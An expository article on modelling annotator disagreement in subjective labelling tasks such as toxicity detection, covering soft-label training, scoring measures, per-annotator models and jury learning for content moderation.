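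Some of these differences are probably due to chance. Cross-entropy and ordinary KL divergence differ only by the entropy of the target, which training cannot affect, so they should produce equally good networks. Yet their accuracies on the separate test set differed by 0.3 percentage points, even averaged over ten runs. Adding soft labels improved accuracy on that set by 0.1 to 0.5 points, which is hard to distinguish from that variation, although two of the three improvements passed a significance test. The gains in cross-validation and on stems are more convincing.

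The official labels did not come from the crowd's majority vote, so the soft labels might have helped simply by adding information. Fornaciari and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with majority labels as the main target. Accuracy still improved on both tasks, but the F1 score for stems now fell with all three losses.

### When soft labels help

In *A Case for Soft Loss Functions*, Uma and colleagues had already found that Peterson's approach worked for several tasks besides image recognition. Their 2021 survey compared it with many other methods on six datasets. When a dataset was large and had many labels per item from accurate annotators, soft labels produced better models than either merged labels or official ones. On other datasets, combining soft labels with official ones generally gave the best results on conventional measures such as accuracy. An earlier comparison by Jamison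 and Gurevych (2015), which used only conventional measures, found no advantage for soft labels over official or merged ones.

The quality of the labels varied between datasets. The CIFAR images had 51 labels each, from annotators who agreed with the official label 95% of the time. LabelMe, a collection of photographs of places, had an average of 2.5 labels per image, and its annotators agreed with the official label only 69% of the time. With two or three labels per image, the share of annotators who chose a given label has a standard error of around 0.3 when opinion is fairly evenly split.

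But some of the annotators' apparent errors arose because LabelMe's categories overlap. Many pictures fit "street", "inside city" and "tall building" equally. Uma and colleagues show a photograph that every annotator labelled "inside city" although the official label is "street". A model that predicted the annotators' labels perfectly would be marked wrong on this picture in a test of accuracy. When Uma and colleagues merged the eight categories into three, the majority's agreement with the official labels rose from 77% to 95%.

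All six datasets concern questions that Uma and colleagues regard as objective, so their comparison does not cover judgements such as toxicity. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of models and tasks. It tests 14 training methods on six datasets with two pretrained models, one of them a large language model, and some of its tasks allow an item to belong to several categories. Training on soft labels and training on every label separately, two of the simplest methods, performed best in most cases. They beat more elaborate methods, including some that used the evaluation measures as losses.

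### Scoring a predicted spread

Accuracy is a poor way to evaluate these models, because predictions of 0.6 and 0.99 for comment B both count as correct. Cross-entropy distinguishes them, and a developer who has used it as the loss can also use it as the score. The organisers of Learning with Disagreements, a series of competitions, made cross-entropy their main measure in 2023 (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023, *SemEval-2023 Task 11*).

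A drawback is that a perfect prediction scores zero only when the annotators were unanimous. In one of the 2023 datasets, made up of tweets with five labels each, annotators were unanimous on 42% of items and split four to one or three to two on the rest, in about equal numbers. A system that predicted every soft label exactly would still score about 0.34 on this dataset, and the best team scored 0.472. On a dataset of abusive conversations, where 86% of items were unanimous, the best score was 0.185. Much of the gap between the two best scores comes from how often annotators disagreed rather than how well the systems predicted the labels.

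The same thing can happen with individual items. A system that correctly predicts 0.6 for comment B gets a cross-entropy of 0.67. If it also predicts 0.6 for comment A, which everyone found toxic, it gets 0.51, a better score even though the prediction is much worse. Cross-entropy also becomes infinite if a system assigns zero probability to an option that even one annotator chose.

The organisers dropped cross-entropy for the 2025 competition. Leonardelli and colleagues cite an analysis by Rizzi and colleagues (2024), which found that cross-entropy had several counterintuitive properties and that Manhattan distance suited yes-or-no labels better. Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. It gives 0 for the exact prediction on comment B and 0.8 for the poor one on comment A.

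Kurniawan and colleagues propose a closely related measure, soft accuracy, which takes the smaller of the predicted and actual shares for each option and adds them up. When each annotator chooses one label, this equals 1 minus half the Manhattan distance. They recommend it over a score based on Jensen-Shannon divergence, another common measure, when the number has to be easy to interpret. A system that predicts 0.4 for comment B instead of 0.6 gets the majority label wrong. Its soft accuracy is 0.80, while its score based on Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.97, close to the maximum of 1.

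However, Manhattan distance can give the wrong system a better score when each item has few labels. Suppose one person in ten would find a certain kind of comment toxic, and five annotators judge each comment. About 59% of the comments will get no "toxic" labels. A system that correctly predicts 0.1 every time will have an average Manhattan distance of 0.24, while a system that always predicts 0 will get a better score of 0.20. Average cross-entropy does not have this problem, since it is lowest at the true share of 0.1. The organisers' choice therefore made scores easier to read, but it can reward systems for ignoring small minorities.

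Neither measure takes account of the order of the options on a rating scale. In one dataset from the 2025 competition, annotators rated how sarcastic a reply was from 1 to 6. For someone who answers Steve's "hi!" with "hi", two annotators gave a 1, one gave a 2 and one gave a 3, so the shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Compare three predictions:

| Prediction | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance | Wasserstein distance |
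|---|---|---|---|
| The exact shares | 1.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 of the probability moved from 3 to 4 | 1.44 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 of the probability moved from 3 to 6 | 1.44 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the number of points it moves along the scale. Mistaking a 3 for a 6 gives three times the distance of mistaking it for a 4, whereas the two errors are equal under the other two measures. The 2025 organisers used Wasserstein distance for rating scales and Manhattan distance for unordered labels.

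Developers can also build the order of the rating scale into training. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, trained a language model with losses that compare cumulative shares, which are the shares of annotators who gave a rating of 1, of 2 or less, of 3 or less, and so on. An error that moves probability to a distant rating changes more of these shares than one that moves it to an adjacent rating.

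### The people behind the shares

One of the 2023 datasets contains 1,120 tweets about immigration and Brexit. Three Muslim immigrants in the UK and three people from outside that group judged whether each tweet was hate speech. Leonardelli and colleagues report that whenever the two groups disagreed completely, the immigrants saw hate speech and the others did not. Each of these tweets has a soft label of 0.5, which, as with comments B and C, does not show that the annotators split by group.

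Hiring more annotators in the same proportions would make the estimate of 0.5 more precise without revealing the division between the groups. Changing the proportions would change the label. It would be 0.17 with one immigrant and five other annotators, if each voted as their group did. Adding a loss on individual annotations, as some newer models described by Xu and Jurgens do, does not help if the model still outputs only one distribution per item. To learn how the people targeted by a tweet would judge it, a moderator needs a model that also accounts for who is judging.

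## How does a model learn each annotator's judgement?

A model that predicts each annotator's labels takes a text and an annotator identifier as input and estimates p(label | text, annotator). A developer could train a separate model for each annotator, but few annotators label enough texts for that. Most designs therefore share part of the model between annotators and keep the rest specific to each one.

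The shared part limits which differences between people a model can learn. In the first section's example of five annotators, suppose comment B contains swearing but no prejudice, comment C expresses prejudice politely, and comment A contains both swearing and prejudice. Annotators 1, 2 and 3 called A and B toxic, so they seem to object to swearing. Annotators 4 and 5 called A and C toxic, so they seem to object to prejudice.

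### One output head per annotator

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, built a model in which all annotators share a text encoder but each has their own output layer, or head. The encoder is BERT, a pretrained language model that turns a text x into a vector h(x) of 768 numbers. For annotator j:

p(label | x, j) = softmax(W_j h(x) + b_j)

Each annotator j has their own W_j and b_j, and softmax converts the scores for the options into probabilities. Training on a label from annotator 4 updates head 4 and the encoder, but no other head. If h(x) recorded whether a comment contains swearing and whether it contains prejudice, heads 1, 2 and 3 could base their scores mainly on swearing, and heads 4 and 5 mainly on prejudice. The model would then reproduce all fifteen labels.

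One of the study's two datasets was the Gab Hate Corpus, which has 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators judged whether posts were hate speech. At least three annotators labelled each post, and each annotator labelled about 4,800 posts on average. Davani and colleagues trained four models and compared their predictions with the majority labels. If a model predicted individual annotators' labels, they took a majority vote of its predictions.

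| Model | F1 against majority label | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 57.3 | 20.5 |
| Separate model per annotator | 53.5 | 158.4 |
| Shared encoder, one layer with an output per annotator | 56.9 | 22.8 |
| Shared encoder, one head per annotator | 59.5 | 22.3 |

Davani and colleagues suggest that models with a separate head for each annotator outperform models trained on majority labels because majority labels can be inconsistent. Even if every annotator is consistent, two posts that contain the same phrase may get opposite majority labels just because different people judged them.

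The model in the third row has a single layer that gives each annotator one score, which a logistic function turns into a probability. On a yes-or-no question, softmax depends only on the difference between two scores, so the designs in the last two rows can represent exactly the same predictions. Only one of them beat majority-label training, so at least some of its gain must come from details of training. Compared with majority-label training, the model with heads had higher precision (59%, up from 50%) but lower recall (60%, down from 69%), so it flagged fewer harmless posts but missed more hateful ones.

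Results were mixed on the second dataset, GoEmotions, in which 82 annotators marked emotions in Reddit posts. Heads did better than majority-label training for two of six emotions and worse for four, though the ranges largely overlapped. Annotators marked fear in only 1.6% of cases, so even the head for an annotator with 1,000 labels would have about 16 examples of it, and some heads had no examples of a given emotion. After Davani and colleagues removed the 29 annotators with fewer than 1,000 labels, heads did better for four of the six emotions.

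Separate predictions also give a measure of uncertainty, the variance of the predicted votes:

variance = (votes for "toxic" × votes for "not toxic") / (all votes)²

If the five heads reproduced the labels in the running example, the variance would be 0 for comment A and 6/25 = 0.24 for B and C, close to the maximum of 0.25. On the Gab posts, this variance tracked real disagreement better than two standard measures, the probability from a single model and the variation in its predictions when parts of the network are switched off at random. The variance averaged 0.170 when the model got the majority label wrong and 0.049 when the model got it right, so a platform could send high-variance posts to human moderators. A model trained only to predict the amount of disagreement did about as well, but the heads also estimate who would object.

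### Annotators with few labels

For a yes-or-no question, each head has 2 × 768 weights and two offsets, or 1,538 numbers, which the model must learn from one person's labels. Suppose annotator 5 had judged only comments A and B. Head 5 could fit those labels by responding to any prejudice, or only to prejudice combined with swearing. C is toxic only under the first rule. Annotator 4's label for C would be a useful clue, but it affects head 5 only through the encoder.

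Large crowdsourced datasets have many such annotators. In *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023) tested heads on 9,814 tweets that 819 people had judged for offensiveness, with each person labelling 60 tweets on average. When every annotator counted equally, heads had an F1 score of 61.9, and a model that predicted the majority label for everyone had 66.8. When every label counted equally, which gave prolific annotators more weight, heads scored 74.2 and the majority-label model 72.0.

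Vitsakis, Parekh and colleagues (2023), in *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di*, also got poor results with heads on these tweets. Annotators gave between 1 and 1,988 labels each, and 91% of them were missing from at least one of the training, development and test sets. But heads also did badly on a dataset with no missing labels, in which three people with different politics had each judged every Arabic tweet for misogyny. Each head had 657 training examples. Adding a hidden layer helped. Vitsakis and colleagues suggest that the heads did badly because the dataset was too small, or because the annotators' labels pulled the shared encoder in conflicting directions.

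### Annotator embeddings

An annotator embedding is a learned vector that represents how one person tends to judge. Mokhberian and colleagues add it to the vector for the text and pass the sum to a classifier that all annotators share. They call the method AART, for "annotator-aware representations for texts":

g(x, a) = e(x) + f(a)

p(label | x, a) = softmax(W g(x, a) + b)

Here e(x) represents the text and f(a) the annotator. The loss has three parts. The first is the cross-entropy on each person's labels, and the second is a penalty on large embeddings. The third is a contrastive term that pulls together the embeddings of people who agreed on a text and pushes apart the embeddings of people who labelled it differently. On the 9,814 tweets, AART scored 69.7 when every annotator counted equally, almost eight points more than heads.

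The formula has a consequence that affects annotators 4 and 5. With two options, only the difference between their scores matters, and this difference is:

w · e(x) + w · f(a) + b

The first term depends only on the text and the second only on the annotator. All 768 numbers in the embedding therefore affect predictions through a single number, which measures how readily the person says "toxic". A model can learn one number from very few labels, which probably helps explain why AART copes with annotators who label few comments. But the model also has to rank comments in the same order for everyone, so it can't fit both annotators 1, 2 and 3, whose labels require B to score higher than C, and annotators 4 and 5, whose labels require the opposite.

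In the running example, each of the five annotators labelled two comments "toxic", so the cross-entropy is lowest when they all have the same number. The model then predicts 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C for every annotator. These predictions are the same as the soft labels, and they are wrong for annotators 4 and 5 on both disputed comments, even though the model trained on their labels.

This happens because the model, as Mokhberian and colleagues describe it, has a single linear layer after the sum. A nonlinear hidden layer before the output would let an annotator's effect depend on the text. If annotator 5 had judged only A and B, the contrastive term would place them near annotator 4, whose labels matched theirs on both texts, and away from annotators 1, 2 and 3. A model with a hidden layer could then use annotator 4's label for C to predict that annotator 5 would call it toxic.

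Mokhberian and colleagues checked what their embeddings captured by adding artificial annotators, half of whom always gave the majority label and half a different one. The two groups separated clearly on a map of the embeddings. The contrastive term alone could produce that separation, so the map does not show that the classifier used the separation well.

DisCo, short for "distribution from context", has the hidden layers that AART's formula lacks. Weerasooriya, Ororbia and colleagues (2023), in *Disagreement Matters*, designed it to model items and annotators jointly. With one further layer left out, the calculation is:

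z = φ(W_P φ([W_I x, W_A a]))

p(label | x, a) = softmax(W_y z)

The square brackets join the item and annotator vectors, and φ is a nonlinear function. DisCo also uses z to predict the distribution of labels the item received and the distribution of labels the annotator gave. For comment B and annotator 4, the three targets are the label "not toxic", a 0.6 share of "toxic" labels for the comment, and a two-thirds share for the annotator. The last target would be the same for all five annotators, so only the individual labels distinguish the two groups here.

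The extra targets help compensate for sparse data, because each training example also carries information about the rest of its row and column in the table of labels. Including them brought predictions closer to the actual share of annotators who chose each label on five of the seven sets of labels that Weerasooriya and colleagues tested. For a new comment, DisCo predicts how every annotator in the training data would label it and averages the predictions. It can therefore estimate how the whole pool would have answered, even if only five annotators would normally have judged the comment. In *LPI-RIT at LeWiDi-2025*, Sawkar, Shetty and colleagues (2025) later extended DisCo with information about the annotators.

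### Partial pooling

In partial pooling, an estimate for one person draws on data from others. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) compares three approaches in latent-truth models. A pooled model gives all annotators the same error rates, while an unpooled model, such as Dawid and Skene's, estimates each person's separately. A partially pooled model assumes that individual rates vary around a population average, and uses the data to estimate both the average and the amount of variation. The less data there is on an annotator, the closer their estimate stays to the average.

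A simple version of the calculation is:

estimate = (n × own rate + k × population rate) / (n + k)

where n is the number of labels from this person and k is how many labels the population rate is worth. Suppose annotators in general call 40% of comments like C toxic, annotator 5 has judged two of them and called both toxic, and k is 10. The estimate for annotator 5 is (2 + 4) / 12 = 0.5, instead of the 1.0 that their own labels suggest. After 20 such comments, all judged toxic, it is (20 + 4) / 30 = 0.8.

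Partial pooling protects against inferring too much from two labels, which could be mistakes. Paun and colleagues found that models with annotator-specific parameters generally did best but could overfit without pooling. *Bayesian modeling of multi-species labeling errors in ecological studies* (2024) reports a similar result for people who identify birds in recordings. Partial pooling improved estimates of their skill most when there were few annotations.

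This works less well for people who really are unusual. Annotator 5 may object to prejudice every time, but the model's estimate will make them look undecided until they have labelled many comments like C. If the model borrowed from annotator 4 instead of the whole population, the estimate would be 1.0 from the start. Borrowing from similar people therefore suits minorities better, provided the model has correctly identified who is similar.

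One way to do this is to group annotators by how often they agree and train an output for each group, as in *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026). In the running example, annotators 4 and 5 would share one output and the other three another, so each output would learn from more labels than a single annotator's head would. The paper reports better results than both majority voting and individual models, with less computation than a model per person requires. Someone who fits neither group would still get the predictions of one of them. Xu and Jurgens warn that pooling annotators by demographic group can likewise hide differences within the group.

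### Past labels in a prompt

A developer can also give a large language model some of an annotator's past labels in the prompt, followed by the new text. The model's parameters are then the same for everyone, and it estimates:

p(label | x, the annotator's past texts and labels)

For annotator 4, the prompt would list comments A and C as toxic and B as not toxic. If the new comment is another polite expression of prejudice, a language model can use what it has learned from other text about people who tolerate swearing but object to prejudice. A head starts without that knowledge. But the three examples would also fit other explanations, such as annotator 4 disliking a topic that A and C share.

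Opt-ICL, the overall winner of both tasks in the 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition, used this approach with Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes a prompt that contains the task, a few facts about the annotator, and as many of that person's past labels as fit into 3,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes). This averaged 16 to 35 labels, depending on the dataset. Where annotators had explained their answers, the prompt included the explanations.

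Sorensen and Choi first trained the model on more than 40 other datasets that involve human variation or uncertainty, then on the competition's own data. In the second stage, each training sequence contained only one annotator's labels. To reduce the loss, the model had to use a person's earlier labels to predict the later ones. This is a form of meta-learning, in which predicting each annotator's labels is a small task and training improves the model's ability to learn new ones.

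The past labels mattered most for the paraphrase ratings, which ran from −5 to 5. The average error was about 1.2 points with about 35 examples in the prompt and about 2.2 with only one. For irony judgements, cutting the prompt to one example raised the error rate only from 28.9% to 30.5%.

Ignatev and colleagues, who came second, prompted general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o without further training. They used ten past labels per annotator and compared two ways to choose them. One picked texts similar to the new one, with a penalty for near-duplicates. The other picked examples that matched the annotator's usual mix of labels. For annotator 4 and a new comment like C, the first method would be likely to pick C, while the second would pick about two "toxic" examples for every "not toxic" one. Neither method was clearly better overall.

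The models learned individual habits. One annotator in the paraphrase dataset often gave a 0 to unrelated questions where colleagues gave negative scores. The models tended to copy this, and never predicted a 0 for the two annotators who rarely used it. But they often predicted unanimous answers for texts that looked straightforward, even though annotators had disagreed about them. In one such exchange, someone recalls when the rupee was made of silver and one coin was a day's salary, and the reply is "How old are you?" More than half of the annotators found the reply ironic.

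### An adapter for each annotator

Prompts leave a model's parameters alone, whereas an adapter changes them slightly for each person. The usual kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

For a matrix of 768 by 768 weights, an adapter of rank 2 has 3,072 numbers to train instead of 589,824. The adapter changes how the model processes the text, so annotator 4's adapter could increase the effect of prejudice and reduce the effect of swearing, which a single added number cannot do.

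Separate adapters have the same weakness as heads, since each one learns only from one person's labels. They also add up. Ignatev, Paperno and Poesio (2025), in *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation*, calculate that an adapter for RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, needs about 660,000 trainable numbers in total. For 819 annotators that makes 540 million, more than four times the size of RoBERTa itself. They instead train one small network, a hypernetwork, to generate the adapters:

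A, B = H(annotator, layer)

The hypernetwork uses about 5.9 million trainable parameters for 819 annotators. Because the annotators share these parameters, training on one person's label can also change the adapters generated for others. The original model stays unchanged, so a platform could still use it for users whose views the hypernetwork does not cover.

However, the method runs at about a sixteenth of the speed of an ordinary classifier and is sensitive to its settings. With a higher learning rate or less regularisation, the network often learned to predict only the most common label. Ignatev, Paperno and Poesio report better results than AART's on some datasets and worse results on others.

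### What the data must contain

Each annotator must keep the same identifier over time. If a platform gave annotator 4 a new identifier for every session, their labels for B and C might appear to come from two people, and the contrast between those labels would be lost. Weerasooriya and colleagues found few public datasets that show who labelled what, because dataset builders often discard or withhold this information.

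The number of labels per person varies widely between datasets:

| Dataset | Annotators | Mean labels per annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech on Gab | 18 | 4,807 |
| Emotions on Reddit | 82 | 2,371 |
| Paraphrases (training set) | 4 | 400 |
| Irony in English | 74 | 192 |
| Offensive tweets | 819 | 60 |
| Sarcastic replies (training set) | 872 | 29 |

The number of labels needed from each annotator depends on the method. A thousand may be too few for a head if the category is rare, while a prompt can work with ten or twenty. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports that a classifier built to identify annotators from their work did far better with several annotations from the same person than with one. Overlap between annotators also matters. AART's contrastive term compares people only on texts that both have labelled, so if annotators 4 and 5 had never judged the same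 comment, it could not directly bring their embeddings closer.

A new annotator is also a problem for heads, embeddings and hypernetworks that rely on identifiers, because the model has no trained parameters for that person. The developer must either collect some of the person's labels and retrain, or use the model's predictions for a similar annotator. With prompting, the developer only needs to put the new person's labels in the prompt, without retraining.

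## How does jury learning reach a verdict?

Once a platform can predict how each annotator would judge a comment, *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer choose whose predicted judgements count. If the platform followed the majority of all the predictions, the largest group in the dataset would decide the outcome, just as it did with majority labels. In the running example, a jury of annotators 1, 4 and 5 would find comment B harmless and comment C toxic, the reverse of both majority labels.

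Gordon and colleagues argue that developers already have a jury, the people who happened to label their dataset, but rarely think about who is on it. In VentureBeat's *Stanford researchers propose jury learning as a way to mitigate bias*, Gordon recalls a simulation in which other randomly chosen annotators relabelled a popular toxicity dataset and about 40% of the labels flipped.

### From twelve seats to a verdict

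The developer starts with empty jury seats, twelve by default as in American courts, and describes who should fill each one. A description can name a particular annotator, a trait such as "conservative", or a combination of traits, such as Black, LGBTQ+ and female. The dataset has to record these traits, which a short survey of the annotators can provide.

For each new comment, the model predicts how every annotator in the dataset would rate it. In the toxicity data that Gordon and colleagues used, ratings run from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The software then draws annotators at random to fill the seats as described and averages their predicted ratings. It does this for 100 juries, and the verdict is the median of their averages. A comment counts as toxic if the median is at least 1 ("slightly toxic"). If the task has categories instead of a scale, each jury takes a majority vote.

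Suppose there are only five juries, with averages of 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.9. The median is 1.1, so the verdict is "toxic", and the software reports that 60% of the juries reached it. The model may have badly overestimated one juror's rating in the last jury, but the median would still be 1.1 if that jury's average were 1.3.

The median protects the verdict from mistakes about a few jurors, but not from mistakes about most of them. If the model fails to recognise a coded slur, it may underestimate every juror's rating, and all 100 juries will then reach the same wrong verdict. The 60% therefore shows how much the outcome depends on which eligible people are selected for the jury, not how likely the verdict is to be right.

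The developer can also see each juror's past labels, the model's typical error for that juror, and where the juror's predicted rating falls within their group. The developer cannot request more jurors of one kind than the dataset contains, because each juror can fill only one seat on a jury.

When the developer fills seats by group, the average over many juries approaches a simple formula:

average = Σ (seats for the group × the group's mean predicted rating) / number of seats

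The median is usually close to this number, so a jury chosen by group works much like an average of the groups' mean ratings, weighted by each group's number of seats.

### A recommender system for comments

Gordon and colleagues adapted their model from recommender systems, which predict how much someone will like a film from that person's past ratings and other people's. Most films on a streaming service already have ratings, so the service can recommend a film to people who share the tastes of those who liked it. A newly added film has no ratings, which is called the cold start problem. In moderation, every new comment has this problem, so the model must use the comment's text alone to relate it to comments that the annotators have already rated.

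Gordon and colleagues combined BERTweet, a language model pretrained on English tweets, with a recommender network called a Deep & Cross Network. BERTweet encodes the text, and the recommender network adds embeddings for the annotator and the annotator's groups. The group embeddings are trained on ratings from everyone in a group, which helps when an individual has rated few comments. The annotator embedding captures how that individual differs from the groups.

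The network joins these vectors into one long input, x₀, and passes it through three cross layers. In the standard design, each layer computes:

x_(l+1) = x₀ ⊙ (W_l x_l + b_l) + x_l

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. The result contains products of text and annotator features, so an annotator's effect can depend on what the comment is about, unlike in AART's formula. Ordinary hidden layers capture other combinations of features, and the model outputs a single predicted rating.

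Training used 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280. Most rated only 20 comments. If a rating of 1 or more counts as "toxic", two people rating the same comment disagreed 35.9% of the time. Gordon and colleagues first fine-tuned BERTweet on a larger toxicity dataset, then trained the whole model for two passes through the data. Because encoders like BERTweet soon overfit, the researchers then froze it and trained the other parts for eight more passes.

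### Conditional and counterfactual juries

A developer can use a conditional jury, in which some seats depend on the comment's content. Sample code in the paper keeps six seats fixed and gives the other six to women if a tweet contains "#metoo", or to Black jurors if it contains "#blm". The code checks for "#metoo" first, so a tweet with both hashtags gets six extra women and no seats reserved for Black jurors. A misogynistic tweet without either hashtag gets neither group. Gordon and colleagues suggest that software could identify the topic instead, but the developer would still have to decide which people each topic concerns.

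A counterfactual jury is the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. Let p_k be the number of seats that group k has now, p*_k the number it would have after the change, and s_k its predicted rating. To turn a "not toxic" verdict into "toxic", the software solves:

minimise Σ (p_k − p*_k)²

subject to Σ p*_k = 12, Σ p*_k s_k / 12 > 1, and every p*_k a whole number of at least 0

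Suppose one group has a predicted rating of 0.6 and another has 1.6:

| Seats for the group at 0.6 | Seats for the group at 1.6 | Jury average | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | (4.8 + 6.4) / 12 = 0.93 | Not toxic |
| 7 | 5 | (4.2 + 8.0) / 12 = 1.02 | Toxic |

Moving one seat flips the verdict. If the predicted ratings were 0.2 and 1.2, six seats would have to move, because the second group would need ten of the twelve. A moderator could reasonably treat these two comments differently, although both juries initially reach a verdict of "not toxic". With more than two groups, squaring the differences means that taking one seat from each of two groups counts as a smaller change than taking two seats from the same group.

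### Accuracy for individuals and panels

Gordon and colleagues tested the model on 24,545 ratings of 5,000 comments that were not in its training data. They compared it with a BERTweet classifier that makes one prediction per comment for all annotators, and with a version of their own model that used the annotators' groups but not their identities.

| What the model knows | Mean error (points on the 0–4 scale) |
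|---|---|
| Text only | 0.90 |
| Text and groups | 0.81 |
| Text, groups and individual annotators | 0.61 |

An error of 0.90 is close to what one could get without reading the comments. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, analysed most of the same dataset and found that 52% of the ratings were 0 and the average was 0.99, so guessing 0 every time would give an average error of 0.99. The full model's error of 0.61 is a substantial improvement, especially given how few ratings most annotators provided.

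Errors also became more equal across racial groups:

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators in the test | 817 | 1,774 | 424 | 9,087 |
| Mean error, text only | 0.83 | 1.12 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Mean error, full model | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

The gap between the highest and lowest error fell from 0.29 to 0.08, although Black annotators still had the highest.

To test whole juries, Gordon and colleagues needed comments that many people had rated. None had twelve ratings, but 550 had ten, so they treated each comment's ten raters as its jury. The full model's predicted average was off by 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the text-only classifier.

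Knowing who is on the jury matters most when the jury is small. Suppose people's ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of 1. The average rating of ten randomly chosen people will typically differ from the population average by about 1/√10 ≈ 0.32, and that of 100 people by 0.1. A model given information about the jurors can predict part of this difference, but a text-only model cannot, even if it predicts the population average exactly.

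Averaging also cancels some, but not all, of the model's errors about individual jurors. If its errors for ten jurors were independent, an individual error of 0.61 would shrink to about 0.2 for the panel. The actual panel error of 0.27 suggests that the model sometimes misjudges a comment in the same direction for several jurors, and drawing more juries would not remove such errors.

These 550 juries consisted of particular people. When a developer fills seats by group, the people change with every draw and the median evens out most of their individual differences, so the verdict depends mainly on how well the model predicts group averages. Chen and Lee's results are less encouraging on this point. They built a similar model, with text, annotator embeddings and demographic traits, to predict whether each person would want a comment removed. Its AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.74 from text alone.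 (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random removal above a random non-removal.)

Chen and Lee's model matched each group's overall removal rate to within about one percentage point. But for the most toxic comments, the differences it predicted between groups were about half as large as the real ones. If a jury-learning model had the same fault, giving a group more seats would change the verdict on those comments less than it should. Six other model designs did not solve the problem. Correcting the predictions group by group recovered 69% to 81% of the real differences on those comments.

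### Separate experts for different groups

In jury learning, a single network makes the predictions for everyone. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, argue that such a network may fit the largest groups best. Their model, DEM-MoE (for "demographic-aware mixture of experts"), contains several smaller networks, or experts. A gate looks at the text, annotator and demographic embeddings, joined into a vector x, and gives each expert a weight:

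weights = softmax(W x + b)

The model uses only the two or three experts with the highest weights and combines their outputs in proportion to those weights. Extra loss terms keep the model from relying on the same few experts every time and encourage the experts to learn different things. Annotators with similar backgrounds can then share an expert without fully sharing it with everyone else.

Xu and colleagues compared six models, including jury learning, on five datasets. They calculated errors separately for demographic categories such as gender and race.

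| Dataset | DEM-MoE's error compared with the other models |
|---|---|
| Toxicity of online comments | Lowest in every category |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | Lowest in every category except race |
| Doctors' communication with patients | Lowest in every category except gender, where it tied with the best |
| Politeness of emails | Tied with the best for gender and education |
| Safety of chatbot responses | Higher than that of a fine-tuned LLaMA language model |

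DEM-MoE mostly matched or beat jury learning and trained in about half the time. Xu and colleagues chart the size of its lead without listing the numbers, but they say jury learning did "much worse" on the toxicity data. On that data, LLaMA's errors ranged from 0.69 to 0.86 depending on the category, and DEM-MoE's were lower. But when the researchers averaged the predictions for each comment, DEM-MoE was only about as good as the other leading models on toxicity and politeness.

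The toxicity comparison may also be unfair to jury learning. Only 40% of the annotators appeared in both the training and test data, and all unfamiliar annotators shared the same default embedding. That embedding lacks the information about individuals that reduced the error from 0.81 to 0.61 in Gordon and colleagues' test. In actual use, all the jurors come from the training data. Xu and colleagues also used a different text encoder from the original. Their results are good evidence that experts help with unfamiliar annotators, but weaker evidence that experts would improve a jury's verdicts.

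### Juries chosen by moderators

Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators of online communities, mostly on the chat platform Discord, and asked each to choose a twelve-person jury for an imaginary social media platform. The moderators saw a sample of its comments and allocated seats by gender, race and political affiliation. Two used "Other" to mean "anyone", which left 16 juries to analyse.

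The annotators in the dataset were 74% White. Non-White jurors held about three-quarters of the seats on the moderators' juries, 2.9 times their share of the dataset. The share of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times as large as in the dataset, mainly because the dataset included so few non-binary people (about 1% of respondents, according to Chen and Lee). The shares of both men and women fell. Thirteen moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten prioritized groups that the sample comments targeted.

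Gordon and colleagues then compared the juries' verdicts with those of the text-only classifier. On average, 13.6% of classifications changed, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points between moderators. Pairs of annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time on the comments whose verdicts changed, against 37.2% on the rest. For the jurors the moderators had chosen, the jury-learning model's mean error was 0.62 and the text-only classifier's was 1.05.

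The 13.6% figure combines two effects, because the moderators' juries differed from the classifier in both the people they represented and the model that made the predictions. Some verdicts might have changed even with a jury that matched the dataset. A fairer test would use the jury-learning model throughout and change only the jury.

A changed classification also might not change what a platform removes. Gordon and colleagues set the threshold for toxicity at "slightly toxic". In the data Chen and Lee analysed, 48% of ratings met that threshold, but only 15% of responses said that the comment should be removed. Another 27% said it depended on the context. A platform that wants a jury to decide on removals should predict whether jurors would remove the comment, particularly as groups differ in how readily they would remove what they find toxic. Women were more likely than men to want a comment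 removed, although they did not rate the same comments as more toxic.

### Who may choose the jury

In Stanford HAI's *Who Decides?* (2022), Gordon gives the example of a parenting forum whose moderator might want eight parents on the jury. The method would work just as well for a moderator who wanted no women on the jury. *Jury Learning* acknowledges that if a developer selects racist jurors, the model will be racist. Gordon replies in VentureBeat that a malicious or careless developer could exclude people, but that jury learning at least makes the choice explicit. With majority labels, a developer may exclude the same people without knowing it.

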